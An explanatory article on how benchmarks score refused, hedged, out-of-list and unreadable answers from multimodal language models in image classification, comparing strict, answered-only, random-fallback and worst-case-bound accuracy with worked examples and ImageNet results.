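# Refused and unmatched answers in image classification tests of multimodal language models

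## How a written answer becomes a class label

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a set of categories, called classes. Researchers test systems on collections of photographs for which people have already chosen the right class, called the reference label. The best-known collection, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes, including dog breeds, birds, tools and kitchenware. A system's accuracy is the share of photographs for which its label matches the reference label.

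In recent years researchers have run the same tests on multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text. Such a model may name a class, but it may also decline to answer, name two classes at once, use a name that is not on the list, or produce output that the scoring program cannot read. A non-answer is any response that the scoring procedure cannot match to one label of the test. The people running the test must decide how to count non-answers, and their choice can change a model's accuracy by many percentage points.

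Older image classifiers do not raise this problem. A conventional classifier computes one number for each class on a fixed list, and its label is the class with the highest number:

label(x) = argmax over k of s(x, k), for k = 1, …, K

Here x is the image, K is the number of classes and s(x, k) is the score of class k. Some class always has the highest score, so the classifier returns a label even for a blank image. CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, and later relatives such as Google's SigLIP compute their scores differently. One network turns the image into a vector. A second network does the same for each class name, usually set in a phrase like "a photo of a cat", and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A tester can swap in a new list of names without retraining the model, but the class with the highest score still becomes the label, so a CLIP-style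 model cannot abstain either. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of seagulls, which have no class in ImageNet-1k. A fixed-list classifier will assign a picture of a seagull to some other class.

A multimodal model computes scores too, but over the tokens (word fragments) of its vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. This process doesn't restrict the text to names on the class list, so the answer has no label until a program matches it to a class. Testers can restrict the model to the listed classes, as in older classifiers, by allowing only tokens from their names, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2024. Kisel and colleagues note that this makes the model 1,000 times slower for 1,000 classes.

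### Three test formats

Testers use three ways of asking a multimodal model to classify an image. One photograph that Kisel and colleagues discuss can illustrate all three. Its reference label is "lens cap", though the lens is the most conspicuous object in it.

In a closed-world test, the prompt lists all the classes and the model must name one. Kisel and colleagues put all 1,000 ImageNet names into the prompt and ask for the one that best describes the main object. Their program converts the answer and the class names to lower case and accepts only an exact match, so "Lens cap" passes. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, called the object in this photograph "camera lens", which is a fair description but not an ImageNet class. This is an out-of-list answer, which some papers call an out-of-prompt prediction. Earlier models could not process a list that long, and PaliGemma 2, one of the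 five models that Kisel and colleagues tested, still could not.

An open-world test gives the model no list of classes. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) ask "What type of object is in this image?" Kisel and colleagues ask for more detail and give examples of the right level, such as "ceramic coffee mug with floral pattern". For the lens-cap photograph, a model might write "black plastic cap on a camera lens". The tester must then map that phrase to one of the 1,000 classes by comparing strings, measuring closeness of meaning or using a second model as judge.

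In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists a few options, usually four, one of them correct. The tester can draw the wrong options at random or pick names that resemble the right one. Kisel and colleagues used a language model to find the class names closest to "lens cap" and got "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap". The model being tested is given those three and "lens cap" as options A to D and should answer with only one letter.

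Papers differ in how they use "closed world" and "open world". Conti and colleagues treat multiple-choice questions as a kind of closed-world test because they also give the model a fixed set of answers. It is still useful to separate the two, because out-of-list answers become more frequent as the list grows, and Kisel and colleagues saw none with four options. In tests of multimodal models, "open world" means only that the answer is free text. In computer vision, the term also has an older meaning, which is that a system can notice an unfamiliar class and learn it.

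### From the prompt to the score

Responses in every format go through the same steps. The tester sends a prompt with the image, and the model generates text. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company's filter may block the exchange. The tester's program then extracts the answer, for instance by reading one field of a JSON object (a common format for structured data) or by finding a single letter. The program maps the extracted string to a class and compares that class with the reference label.

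A non-answer can arise at one step and go unnoticed until a later one. The examples below show how the main kinds might look for the lens-cap photograph. "Camera lens" is a real answer, and the other wordings are invented.

| Kind of non-answer | Sample response | Where it begins | Where scoring breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with this image." | Generation or provider's filter | Extraction or mapping |
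| Statement of uncertainty | "I don't know what this object is." | Generation | Mapping |
| Hedged answer | "A lens cap or a bottle cap", or only "camera equipment" | Generation | Mapping |
| Out-of-list answer | "camera lens" | Generation | Mapping |
| Parse failure | `{"1": "lens cap"` with the closing brace missing | Generation | Extraction |
| Empty or cut-off output | "The main object in this image is a" | Generation or provider's filter | Extraction |

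Refusals reach the tester in several ways, the simplest being ordinary text. In 2024 a developer posted a raw response from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in a forum thread titled *The refusal in the API is always null*. The request contained no image and asked for help with a bomb. The model's apology arrived as normal content, with the refusal field empty and the stop code for a finished answer. A scoring program that checks only those two fields would pass the apology to the mapping step as if it were a class name.

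Filters can report blocked content through a status or error code. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of developer documentation, the company's safety classifiers return the code "refusal" inside a response that otherwise counts as successful. OpenAI has a code for content that its filter has removed. The reference page for OpenAI's *Cancel a response* also lists an error for images that violate the company's content policy, next to errors for files that are too large or fail to download. A script that discards all failed requests would therefore discard the blocked images too. Anthropic also suggests sending a refused request to another of its models and offers to automate the switch. In a test, this means that some labels may come from a model other than the one under study.

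A refusal can be correctly formatted. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, tested some questions with their images removed. Models of the GPT-5 family occasionally returned a valid JSON object with an empty answer field and an explanation in Japanese that the model could not answer because the figure was missing. A parser can read such an object, but there is no answer to map.

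Whether a vague or unlisted answer becomes a non-answer depends on how answers are mapped to classes. Conti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "dog" when the reference label is "pug", which is correct but too general. ImageNet lists breeds and has no class called "dog", so exact matching finds no label. A program that picks the class name nearest in meaning always finds one, though it may be wrong. In their open-world prompt, Kisel and colleagues tell the model to describe the appearance of anything it cannot identify, and give "blurry human silhouette" as an example. The mapping then turns that description into one of the 1,000 classes, so the results don't show that the model had difficulty. Their closed-world test instead records "I don't know" as one of four kinds of out-of-list answer, along with fragments of a listed name, names from another widely used version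 of the ImageNet list, and everything else.

A single parse failure can invalidate several labels. In *WorldPhy* (2026), a robotics benchmark, each response contains seven predictions, and all seven are invalid if the response is unreadable. The same can happen in image classification when testers send photographs in batches. Kisel and colleagues sent ten per request to two of the models they tested and asked for a single JSON object, so one misplaced bracket could invalidate all ten labels. Providers can now force a model's output into a fixed format, but OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide lists two exceptions, safety refusals and answers that hit the length limit before they are complete.

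That limit is the usual cause of cut-off output, and both companies mark it with its own code. Output can also be cut off when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a single model setting and type of input, up to 36 of 1,319 harmless requests timed out or led to reasoning that never ended. The researchers could not give those responses a verdict because they contained neither an answer nor a refusal.

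Comparing the answer with the reference label also involves rules. Kisel and colleagues relabelled part of ImageNet, allowed several correct labels per photograph and treated pairs such as "laptop" and "notebook computer" as one class. When their annotators found that no ImageNet class fitted a photograph, Kisel and colleagues counted any response as correct, so even "I don't know" would be marked correct.

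### Responses that refuse and answer at once

The kinds in the table can overlap within a single response. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, examined this with questions that the image cannot settle, for example because they rest on a false premise or need context from outside the picture. They put 900 such questions, about 176 images, to three open models and had another language model, Qwen3.5, sort the responses. The judge gave each response one of four labels:

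- An attempted answer provides or commits to an answer. Hedged answers belong here.
- An evidence-based refusal withholds the answer because the image does not support one.
- A safety-based refusal treats the request as harmful or otherwise disallowed.
- A generic refusal gives no clear reason of either sort.

The judge separately flagged mixed responses, which contain both refusal language and a substantive attempt to answer. An example for the lens-cap photograph would be "I can't identify this with certainty, but it looks like a lens cap." A program that searches the text for a class name would score this as correct, while one that first screens for phrases such as "I can't" would count it as a refusal.

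Mixed responses made up 0.8% to 9.1% of the unmodified models' output, depending on the model and the prompt. Further training that rewarded refusal raised the share to as much as 33.2%. An instruction to refuse when the image gave too little evidence raised the overall refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. Moving that instruction from before the question to after it lowered the rate in two models and raised it in the third. These rates come from questions built to be unanswerable, so they are weak evidence of how often a model will refuse a question about an ordinary photograph. When Suresh and colleagues asked the same models only to describe the images, none of them refused.

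The counts also show how much the labels depend on the judge's interpretation. The written definition of an attempted answer includes responses that also contain refusal language, so most mixed responses should get that label. For one retrained model, however, the judge labeled only 3 of 900 responses as attempted answers and flagged 277 as mixed. At least 274 responses were therefore labeled refusals even though the same judge had found a substantive attempt to answer in them. Perhaps the judge didn't think these attempts committed to an answer. Another judge, or a human reader, could reasonably have labeled them attempted answers.

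The same difficulty arises with text-only questions. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge records separately whether a response abstains and whether it attempts an answer, and a response that does both is a partial abstention. The researchers altered the internal activations of five models to make them abstain more. Four of the models mostly abstained outright, while Qwen 3.5 did so in 28% of its responses and abstained partially in another 60%. Of its 180 partial abstentions, 173 rejected the premise of the question and at most seven could have been hedged answers. The "partial" label therefore covers quite different behaviour.

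The schemes classify a bare "I don't know" differently. Kisel and colleagues count it as an out-of-list answer. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), a study of text models, uses it as the standard example of a complete refusal. It would be a generic refusal under Suresh and colleagues' definitions because it gives no reason. It would not count as a refusal in *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which includes a test with the images withheld, because the model must state that it cannot answer without the missing visual information.

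## How the counting rule changes an accuracy figure

The accuracy figure still depends on the rule for non-answers after a tester has sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers. Let N be the number of images, C the number of correct answers and U the number of non-answers, so N − C − U answers are wrong. Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 images. Model A answers every time and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. Model B gets 660 right and 140 wrong, and gives 200 non-answers.

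Strict accuracy divides the correct answers by all the images, C/N, so it counts a non-answer as wrong. Model A scores 70.0% and model B scores 66.0%. Answered-only accuracy divides the correct answers by only the images that received a matchable answer, C/(N − U). Model A stays at 70.0%, but model B rises to 82.5%, with 660 correct answers out of 800. Strict accuracy equals answered-only accuracy multiplied by coverage, the share of images with a matchable answer. For model B, that is 82.5% × 80% = 66.0%.

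In a multiple-choice test with k options, the tester can also replace each non-answer with a randomly drawn option. Each draw has a 1/k chance of being correct, so this random fallback adds U/k correct answers on average, and the expected accuracy is (C + U/k)/N. With four options, B gains an average of 50 correct answers and reaches 71.0%, one point ahead of A, but chance variation in the draws would leave B behind A in about one run in 25. With five options, B gains 40 on average and the models tie. With 1,000 classes, it gains only 0.2, so the result is practically the same as strict accuracy.

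A tester who doesn't want to guess how many of the missing answers would have been right can report a range. Accuracy is C/N if all of them would have been wrong and (C + U)/N if all would have been right. For B the range is 66.0% to 86.0%, which includes A's 70.0%.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | C/N | 70.0% | 66.0% | A |
| Answered-only accuracy | C/(N − U) | 70.0% | 82.5% | B |
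| Random fallback, four options | (C + U/k)/N | 70.0% | 71.0% | B |
| Worst-case bounds | C/N to (C + U)/N | 70.0% | 66.0% to 86.0% | Undecided |

All four rows use the formula (C + qU)/N, where q is the share of the missing images that the model would have got right. Strict accuracy sets q to 0, random fallback sets it to 1/k, and the upper bound sets it to 1. Answered-only accuracy sets q to the model's success rate on the images it did answer. This credits B with 82.5% of the 200 missing images, or 165, for a total of 825 out of 1,000.

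By this formula, B ties A when 660 + 200q = 700, which means q is 20%, or 40 of the 200 missing images. Those 200 images may be much harder than the other 800, so B might not reach 20% on them even though it got 82.5% of the others right. If A had non-answers too, there would be two unknown rates and no single break-even point.

### When dropping non-answers is harmless

Answered-only accuracy is a fair estimate for the whole collection if B would have done equally well on the images it left out. This would be true, apart from chance variation, if a network fault had deleted 200 responses at random. But if the 200 images were blurred photographs and B would have got only half of them right, its accuracy on all 1,000 images would be 76.0%, which is 6.5 points lower than the answered-only figure.

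Statisticians have studied this problem since long before language models, mostly for surveys and medical trials with missing responses. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, applied their theory to image classifiers that can decline to answer. Predictions are missing completely at random if the gaps are a uniformly random subset of the images. They are missing at random, a weaker condition despite the similar name, if the gaps may follow a pattern but the images themselves fully explain it. If the gaps depend on whether the answer would have been right even among images that look alike, the predictions are missing not at random. Answered-only accuracy represents the whole collection only in the first case, which Choe and colleagues call unrealistic. (Strictly, it is enough that the success rate is the same on answered and unanswered images.)

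When predictions are missing at random, but not completely at random, a tester can correct for the pattern. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 images are sharp and 400 are blurred. B answers all the sharp ones and gets 540 right. It answers half of the blurred ones and gets 120 of those 200 right. Its total is still 660 out of 800. The 200 images it didn't answer are all blurred, and its success rate on blurred images is 60%, so the best estimate is that it would get 120 of them right. This raises the estimate for the full collection to 780 out of 1,000, or 78.0%. Choe and colleagues make the same kind of correction, using a statistical model of how success depends on the image instead of two hand-made groups.

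The correction requires two conditions. First, for any given image, whether the classifier abstains must be independent of whether its answer would be correct. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds if the test images are independent of the training data, because the classifier then has no access to the reference labels. Second, every image must have some chance of receiving an answer, which is harder to satisfy. If B never answers blurred photographs, its other answers provide no information about how it would do on them, and its true accuracy could be anywhere within the bounds.

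Multimodal models probably break the second condition often. Testers commonly run them at temperature zero, as *JMed48k* did, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. A model that refuses an image once will then usually refuse it again. Choe and colleagues also assume that the classifier forms a prediction and then hides it, but a multimodal model that refuses may never have produced a class name.

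An example from the same paper shows how far answered-only accuracy can exceed full accuracy. A classifier gets every image right in one half of a collection of 100. It is 80% accurate on the other half, but abstains on four out of five images there. It makes 60 predictions and gets 58 right, an answered-only accuracy of 97%. Its full accuracy, without the option to abstain, would have been 90%. A second classifier abstains in the same way but is only 60% accurate on the harder half. Its answered-only accuracy is 93% and its full accuracy is 80%. The two classifiers therefore differ by ten points in full accuracy but only about three in answered-only accuracy.

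Abstaining more can also raise the score of an unchanged model. Choe and colleagues took one classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and made two versions that would give identical predictions if they answered every image. One answered only when the top class had a probability of at least 0.8, and the other when it had at least 0.5. The share of images answered was 20 percentage points lower for the 0.8 version, and its Brier score on those images was 0.06 higher. The Brier score also takes account of the probabilities that the classifier assigns.

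### Bounds that need no assumption

The range from C/N to (C + U)/N is an instance of what econometricians call worst-case or Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them by splitting a probability into an observed and an unobserved part. For accuracy the split is:

P(correct) = P(correct | answered) × P(answered) + P(correct | not answered) × P(not answered)

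For B this is 0.825 × 0.8 + q × 0.2. Only q is unknown, and it can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the range of possible accuracies is always as wide as the share of non-answers, here 20 percentage points.

A larger test does not narrow the range of possible accuracies, because the number of non-answers grows with the number of images. Manski calls this an identification problem, as distinct from sampling error, which shrinks as a test grows. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) shows how to report both by filling in the missing values with the lowest possible value, then with the highest, and extending each end of the resulting range by a margin for sampling error. For B, a 95% interval calculated this way runs from about 63.5% to 87.8%. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, it would still run from about 65.2% to 86.6%.

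Critics usually object that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, and Cochran later played it down for this reason. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, makes the same point about medical and social studies, where the bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero. The bounds on B's advantage over A also include zero, running from −4 to +16 points, so they cannot by themselves show which model is more accurate.

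Manski does not think this justifies assuming the problem away. He considers the assumption that data are missing at random rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. By "missing at random" he means that the missing outcomes have the same distribution as the observed ones, which is closer to what Choe and colleagues call missing completely at random. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. He recommends starting with the bounds and then adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see what each contributes.

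One mild assumption is that B would do no better on the missing images than on the ones it answered, which lowers its upper bound from 86.0% to 82.5%. A second is that B would do at least as well as chance on them, which is 25% with four options. This raises its lower bound from 66.0% to 71.0% and puts B ahead of A throughout the range. The ranking depends on the second assumption, which can fail. In *JMed48k*, 52 pharmacy questions had drawings of chemical structures or reactions as options. All 19 models scored below chance (16.7%) on these questions, and the best scored 9.6%.

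Testers can also estimate q by asking again. *JMed48k* recorded 746 refusals from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on questions with their images removed, then repeated those questions with explicit permission to guess and got 725 readable answers. GPT-5 was right 25.0% of the time and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, against about 20% by chance. These rates are well below the models' accuracy on the other questions without images, so the refusals fell mainly on questions that the models could not answer from the text. The rate could be quite different with an image present. A new prompt may also change how the model behaves, so the result only estimates what it would have answered the first time.

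The researchers then used these rates to recalculate how much the images helped, measured as accuracy with images minus accuracy without them. Without images, GPT-5 had refused 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini had refused 20.3%.

| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | +22.9 points | +23.1 points |
| Left out | +17.0 points | +12.2 points |
| Filled with the measured guessing rate | +20.1 points | +18.1 points |

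Images appear to help the two models equally if refusals count as wrong, but they appear to help GPT-5 nearly five points more if the refused questions are left out. Using the measured guessing rate gives results in between, and this treatment has the most direct evidence of the three.

### Comparing both models on the images B answered

Answered-only accuracy compares B on 800 images with A on 1,000. One remedy is to score both models on the 800 images that B answered. Suppose A gets 600 of these right, and also 100 of the 200 that B did not answer.

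| Images | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 800 that B answered | 600 (75.0%) | 660 (82.5%) |
| 200 that B did not answer | 100 (50.0%) | Unknown |
| All 1,000 | 700 (70.0%) | 660 plus an unknown number |

B's lead falls from 12.5 points to 7.5 when A's score excludes the 200 images that B skipped. A was less accurate on those images, scoring 50% on them and 75% on the rest. This suggests that the images B skipped are not a random subset, but the evidence is indirect, since images that are hard for A need not be hard for B.

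B is more accurate on these 800 images, but the comparison doesn't show that it is more accurate in general, because B's own behaviour determined which images were included. If A could also withhold 200 answers, and 150 of its 300 errors were among them, it would get 650 of the remaining 800 right, or 81.3%, close to B's 82.5%. Adding a third model with its own non-answers would shrink the shared set again, and the scores of A and B could change even though their answers had not.

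The comparison also doesn't show how B would do on the other 200 images. The break-even point is still 40, so B could tie with A overall by getting only 20% of them right, against A's 50%. The table does show that the models could be useful together. Someone who took B's answers where it gave them and used A's for the rest would get 760 images right, more than either model's strict score.

### Arguments for and against each rule

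Suppose a museum needs labels for 1,000 photographs and model B labels 660 correctly. The strict accuracy of 66.0% is exactly the figure the museum needs, because it measures the share of photographs that get a correct label, whatever the reason for the gaps. For a researcher who wants to know how well B recognises objects, however, 200 observations are missing. If a company's filter blocked the photograph of the lens cap, or the model left out a closing bracket, the failure is no evidence that the model cannot recognise a lens cap, but strict accuracy counts it as an error, just like an answer of "shower cap".

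Another advantage of strict accuracy is that a model cannot improve its score by not answering. The *JMed48k* researchers chose it as their main rule for this reason and because it keeps the denominator the same for every model. They count refusals, unreadable output, server errors and missing responses as wrong. Medical researchers have a comparable rule. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* compares ChatGPT with other methods of classifying 300 ovarian and other pelvic masses as benign or malignant. Its main analysis counts an inconclusive answer as a missed cancer if the mass was malignant and as a false alarm if it was benign. A second analysis leaves out inconclusive answers.

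Education researchers have argued over the same choice for years. Until 2012, PISA, the international comparison of school students, scored every missing response as wrong. Since 2015 it has treated questions students did not reach as if they were never asked, while skipped questions still count as wrong. According to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, some specialists think missing responses should never count as wrong. Others reply that this is a decision about what the test should reward, which data cannot settle. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* recounts an objection by the psychometrician Steffi Pohl and two colleagues that current reporting mixes ability with test-taking behaviour, and does so differently for different students. The same objection applies to a ranking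 of models whose companies have different refusal policies.

Answered-only accuracy shows how far to trust the labels a model does give, which is useful to someone who has another way to handle the gaps, such as having a person check every unlabelled image. But it is easy to exploit in rankings, since a model that answers one image correctly and refuses 999 scores 100%. Leaving out unclear cases can also bias the figure unintentionally. In heart scans, for example, the unclear ones are the most likely to be misread, and *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness of 64-slice or higher computed tomography angiography* calls excluding them the least preferred method because it can favour the test.

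Some researchers report accuracy both with invalid responses excluded and with them counted as wrong. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) did so in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* because an invalid response may reflect a weakness of the model or of the test procedure. They put 851 questions about charts to eight older models, ten times each, and the share of valid responses ranged from 32% to 83%. On one of their six tests, which consists largely of misleading charts, the small model Pix2Struct came first when invalid responses were excluded, but GPT-4V came first when they counted as wrong. On another test, GPT-4V trailed people by 6 points when invalid responses were excluded and by 26 when they counted as wrong.

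Verma and colleagues call the accuracy on valid responses an upper bound. This is true only if a model would do no better on the questions it failed to answer properly than on the others. In the example of A and B, the accuracy on valid responses is 82.5%, while the upper bound without this assumption is 86.0%.

The argument for random fallback is that it treats models that decline to answer and models that guess equally. In a four-option test, a model that guesses blindly on 200 images will get about 50 right, and strict accuracy counts those guesses as correct. Random fallback gives a model that declines to answer the same credit. But the model never gave those correct answers, so the museum could not use them. If B's answers are missing because of a formatting fault, random fallback still credits it with about 50, which may be far too few.

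None of these rules gives credit for declining when an answer would have been wrong. Choe and colleagues discuss a score that does, by adding the correct answers to the abstentions on images that the classifier would have got wrong. In their example with 100 images, the first classifier would score 90% without abstaining and the second 80%, but this score puts the second ahead, with 72% to the first's 66%. The second classifier benefits because more of the predictions it withheld were wrong. Calculating the score also requires knowing those predictions, which testers of multimodal models rarely do. Penalising wrong answers also rewards caution, and it requires only the responses.

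## Answers outside a list of 1,000 ImageNet classes

In the closed-world test by Kisel and colleagues, the prompt listed all 1,000 ImageNet names, but every model sometimes gave a name that was not among them. InternVL3.5, an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, did so for 0.9% of the photographs, OpenAI's GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5%, and LLaVA-OneVision, an open research model, for 26.8%. If these out-of-list answers count as wrong, InternVL3.5 scores slightly higher than Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL moved ahead by more than two points when Kisel and colleagues instead assigned each out-of-list answer to the listed class nearest in meaning.

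### Original and corrected labels

The test used 31,250 photographs, 50 for each of 625 classes. Kisel and colleagues left out most wild animals, which people without expert training find very hard to label, but kept about 120 dog breeds. The prompt still listed the other 375 classes, so a model could choose those too.

Each photograph has one original label from 2012. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this label typically comes from the search query that retrieved the photograph and often doesn't name the most prominent object. For the model test, trained annotators working for the same research group relabeled the photographs, marking every object that belongs to an ImageNet class. They found more than one valid label for 37.9% of the photographs and none for 4.3%. They rejected the original label for 13.8%, including the photographs with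 no valid label.

The four models' strict accuracy was about 6 to 9 points higher on the corrected labels than on the original ones. EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, scored about 90% on both. Kisel and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent weakness of multimodal models comes from faulty labels and test procedures.

However, part of the rise comes from more lenient scoring. If a photograph has several valid labels, a model can give any of them, and if it has none, any answer counts as correct. The second rule alone can add up to 4.3 points. Both rules can also raise the score of a model that makes many errors on the original labels by more than they raise EVA-02's.

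The corrected labels also contain errors. Kisel and colleagues sent 2,972 photographs back to the annotators, each with at least one valid label but whose original label had been rejected. The annotators saw the original label, the corrected labels, GPT-4o's answer and a CLIP-style model's answer in random order, without knowing the source of each. When GPT-4o's answer was a listed class that disagreed with the corrected labels, the annotators adopted or added it about half the time. These revisions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2,972 photographs from 34% to 55%. Some of this increase could have come from annotators deferring to plausible suggestions, even anonymous ones.

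The original labels are worse, but they are the simpler basis for comparing counting rules because each photograph has exactly one label and no model gets unearned points.

### Three accuracies from the same answers

Kisel and colleagues first measured strict accuracy, counting every out-of-list answer as wrong. They then used a text encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, to remap each of those answers to the class whose name had the closest vector. They left listed answers unchanged. For each model, they used the encoder that had worked best in their open-world test on the same photographs, which may slightly favour remapping.

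The paper doesn't report answered-only accuracy, but it can be calculated by dividing overall accuracy by coverage. For Qwen3-VL, overall accuracy is 63.86% and coverage is 89.5%, so answered-only accuracy is about 71.4%. The last column of the table gives the result for each model.

| Model | Out-of-list answers | Strict accuracy | Accuracy after remapping | Answered-only accuracy (calculated) |
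|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.40% | 76.40% | 79.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.14% | 64.31% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.86% | 66.74% | 71.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.40% | 52.66% | 59.3% |

Under strict accuracy, InternVL3.5 leads Qwen3-VL by 0.28 points, or about 88 of 31,250 photographs, a difference small enough to be chance. After remapping, Qwen3-VL has a clear lead of 2.43 points, or about 760 photographs. Its lead in answered-only accuracy is 6.7 points. Remapping also reverses the order on the corrected labels, from a 1.0-point lead for InternVL3.5 to a 1.9-point lead for Qwen3-VL.

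The worst-case bounds for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 overlap, so they don't determine which model is more accurate. Qwen3-VL's accuracy could be anywhere from 63.9% to 74.4%, and InternVL3.5's from 64.1% to 65.0%. But even if all of InternVL3.5's out-of-list answers were counted as correct, Qwen3-VL would need only about 11% of its own counted as correct to rank higher. GPT-4o ranks first however these answers are counted, because its lower bound of 75.4% is above every other model's upper bound.

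LLaVA-OneVision's position depends most on the scoring rule. It trails InternVL3.5 by 20.7 points in strict accuracy, 11.7 after remapping and 5.4 in answered-only accuracy. A reader who saw only the strict accuracy would think it recognises far fewer objects than InternVL3.5, but the answered-only accuracy suggests a fairly modest difference.

Remapping also gives a measured value for q, the share of missing images that a model would have got right. The gains in the table imply that remapping produced the original label for about 19% of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers, 20% of InternVL3.5's, 27% of Qwen3-VL's and 35% of LLaVA-OneVision's. Using answered-only accuracy amounts to assuming rates between 59% and 80%, which is much too high if remapping is a good guide.

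Remapping estimates what an answer meant. A model that had to choose again from the list might do better or worse than its remapped answers, but Kisel and colleagues didn't ask the models a second time.

### Photographs that attract out-of-list answers

The corrected labels can be used to check whether the models' out-of-list answers were spread randomly across the photographs. The table groups the photographs by how many valid labels they have and whether the original label is one of them, and gives each model's out-of-list rate for each group.

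| Photographs | Share of test | InternVL3.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valid label, original label valid | 51.8% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 8.7% | 23.6% |
| Several valid labels, original label valid | 34.4% | 0.7% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 28.8% |
| One valid label, original label wrong | 6.1% | 0.8% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 28.1% |
| Several valid labels, original label wrong | 3.5% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 31.2% |
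| No valid label | 4.3% | 2.5% | 16.4% | 24.2% | 42.5% |

All four models gave answers outside the list most often on photographs with no valid label. GPT-4o did so nearly five times as often on these photographs as on those in the first row. For LLaVA-OneVision the rate was less than twice as high, so its out-of-list answers depend less on the state of the labels.

When no listed class fits a photograph, an accurate name has to come from outside the list. Strict accuracy on the original labels counts that name as an error, even though any listed class would name something that isn't there. It also counts a correct name from the list as an error when the photograph's original label is wrong. Answered-only accuracy leaves out a disproportionate number of these photographs, which raises the score for a reason that has little to do with how well the model recognizes objects.

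Faulty labels explain only part of the pattern. On photographs whose only valid label matches the original label, remapping gave the right class for 22% of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers and 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's. The published figures imply that the models' listed answers for such photographs were right 88% and 68% of the time, respectively. A tester who corrected for the type of photograph, as in the earlier example of sharp and blurred images, would still overestimate both models' accuracy.

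The lower success rate has two possible explanations. The models may answer outside the list more often when they don't recognise the object, or they may recognise it but use a name that the encoder matches to the wrong class. For instance, Qwen3-VL's answer for the lens-cap photograph, "camera lens", doesn't show that the reference label refers to the cap. People would have to compare a sample of the answers with the photographs to tell how common each explanation is.

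### Four types of out-of-list answer

Kisel and colleagues sorted the out-of-list answers into the four types mentioned earlier. The percentages below are shares of each model's out-of-list answers. InternVL3.5 gave the fewest such answers (271) and LLaVA-OneVision the most (8,364).

| Type | InternVL3.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a listed name | 21.8% | 35.3% | 26.8% | 36.3% |
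| Name from another ImageNet list | 0% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Abstention, such as "I don't know" | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Everything else | 77.1% | 55.1% | 71.5% | 61.1% |

An answer belongs to the first type if it forms part of any listed name, in any word order. It can be a harmless abbreviation or a broader term, such as "terrier", which fits many of the listed breeds. The listed name doesn't have to be the right one, so "cap" would count as part of "lens cap" even if the photograph showed a dog.

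The second type of answer depends on which list of class names the tester puts in the prompt. Kisel and colleagues used names they had revised for *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of wrong labels and overlapping classes. A model that gives a name from the other common list, OpenAI's, may have learned it in training or may be using the ordinary word for the object. Either way, the answer identifies an ImageNet class, and exact matching rejects it only because the tester chose different wording.

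The wording of a class name can matter a great deal for some animals. ImageNet has a class called "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, but almost all of its photographs show pet ferrets. The group renamed the class "domestic ferret". With the old name in the prompt, a model that recognised a pet ferret would have to either name the wrong species or give an answer outside the list.

Abstentions were rare in this test. GPT-4o abstained about 105 times, which is 6.4% of its out-of-list answers and 0.3% of all the photographs it was given. InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision abstained about three times each, and Qwen3-VL never did. The prompts allowed only listed classes as answers and offered no way to decline, so these counts don't measure how often the models were uncertain.

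The last type is the largest for every model. Kisel and colleagues call it "wrong", but it can include answers that describe the photograph well. Qwen3-VL's answer for one photograph of a bridge was "Brooklyn bridge", while the valid labels were "suspension bridge" and "flagpole". That answer is more specific than the class name, and a person would probably accept it if it was the right bridge. The type could also include confident mistakes about objects that have no class.

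### How often remapping finds a valid label

Kisel and colleagues also measured remapping against the corrected labels and report that it led to a correct result for 30.6% to 44.5% of the out-of-list answers, depending on the model. These rates are too high because they include points given automatically for photographs with no valid label. The last column excludes those photographs.

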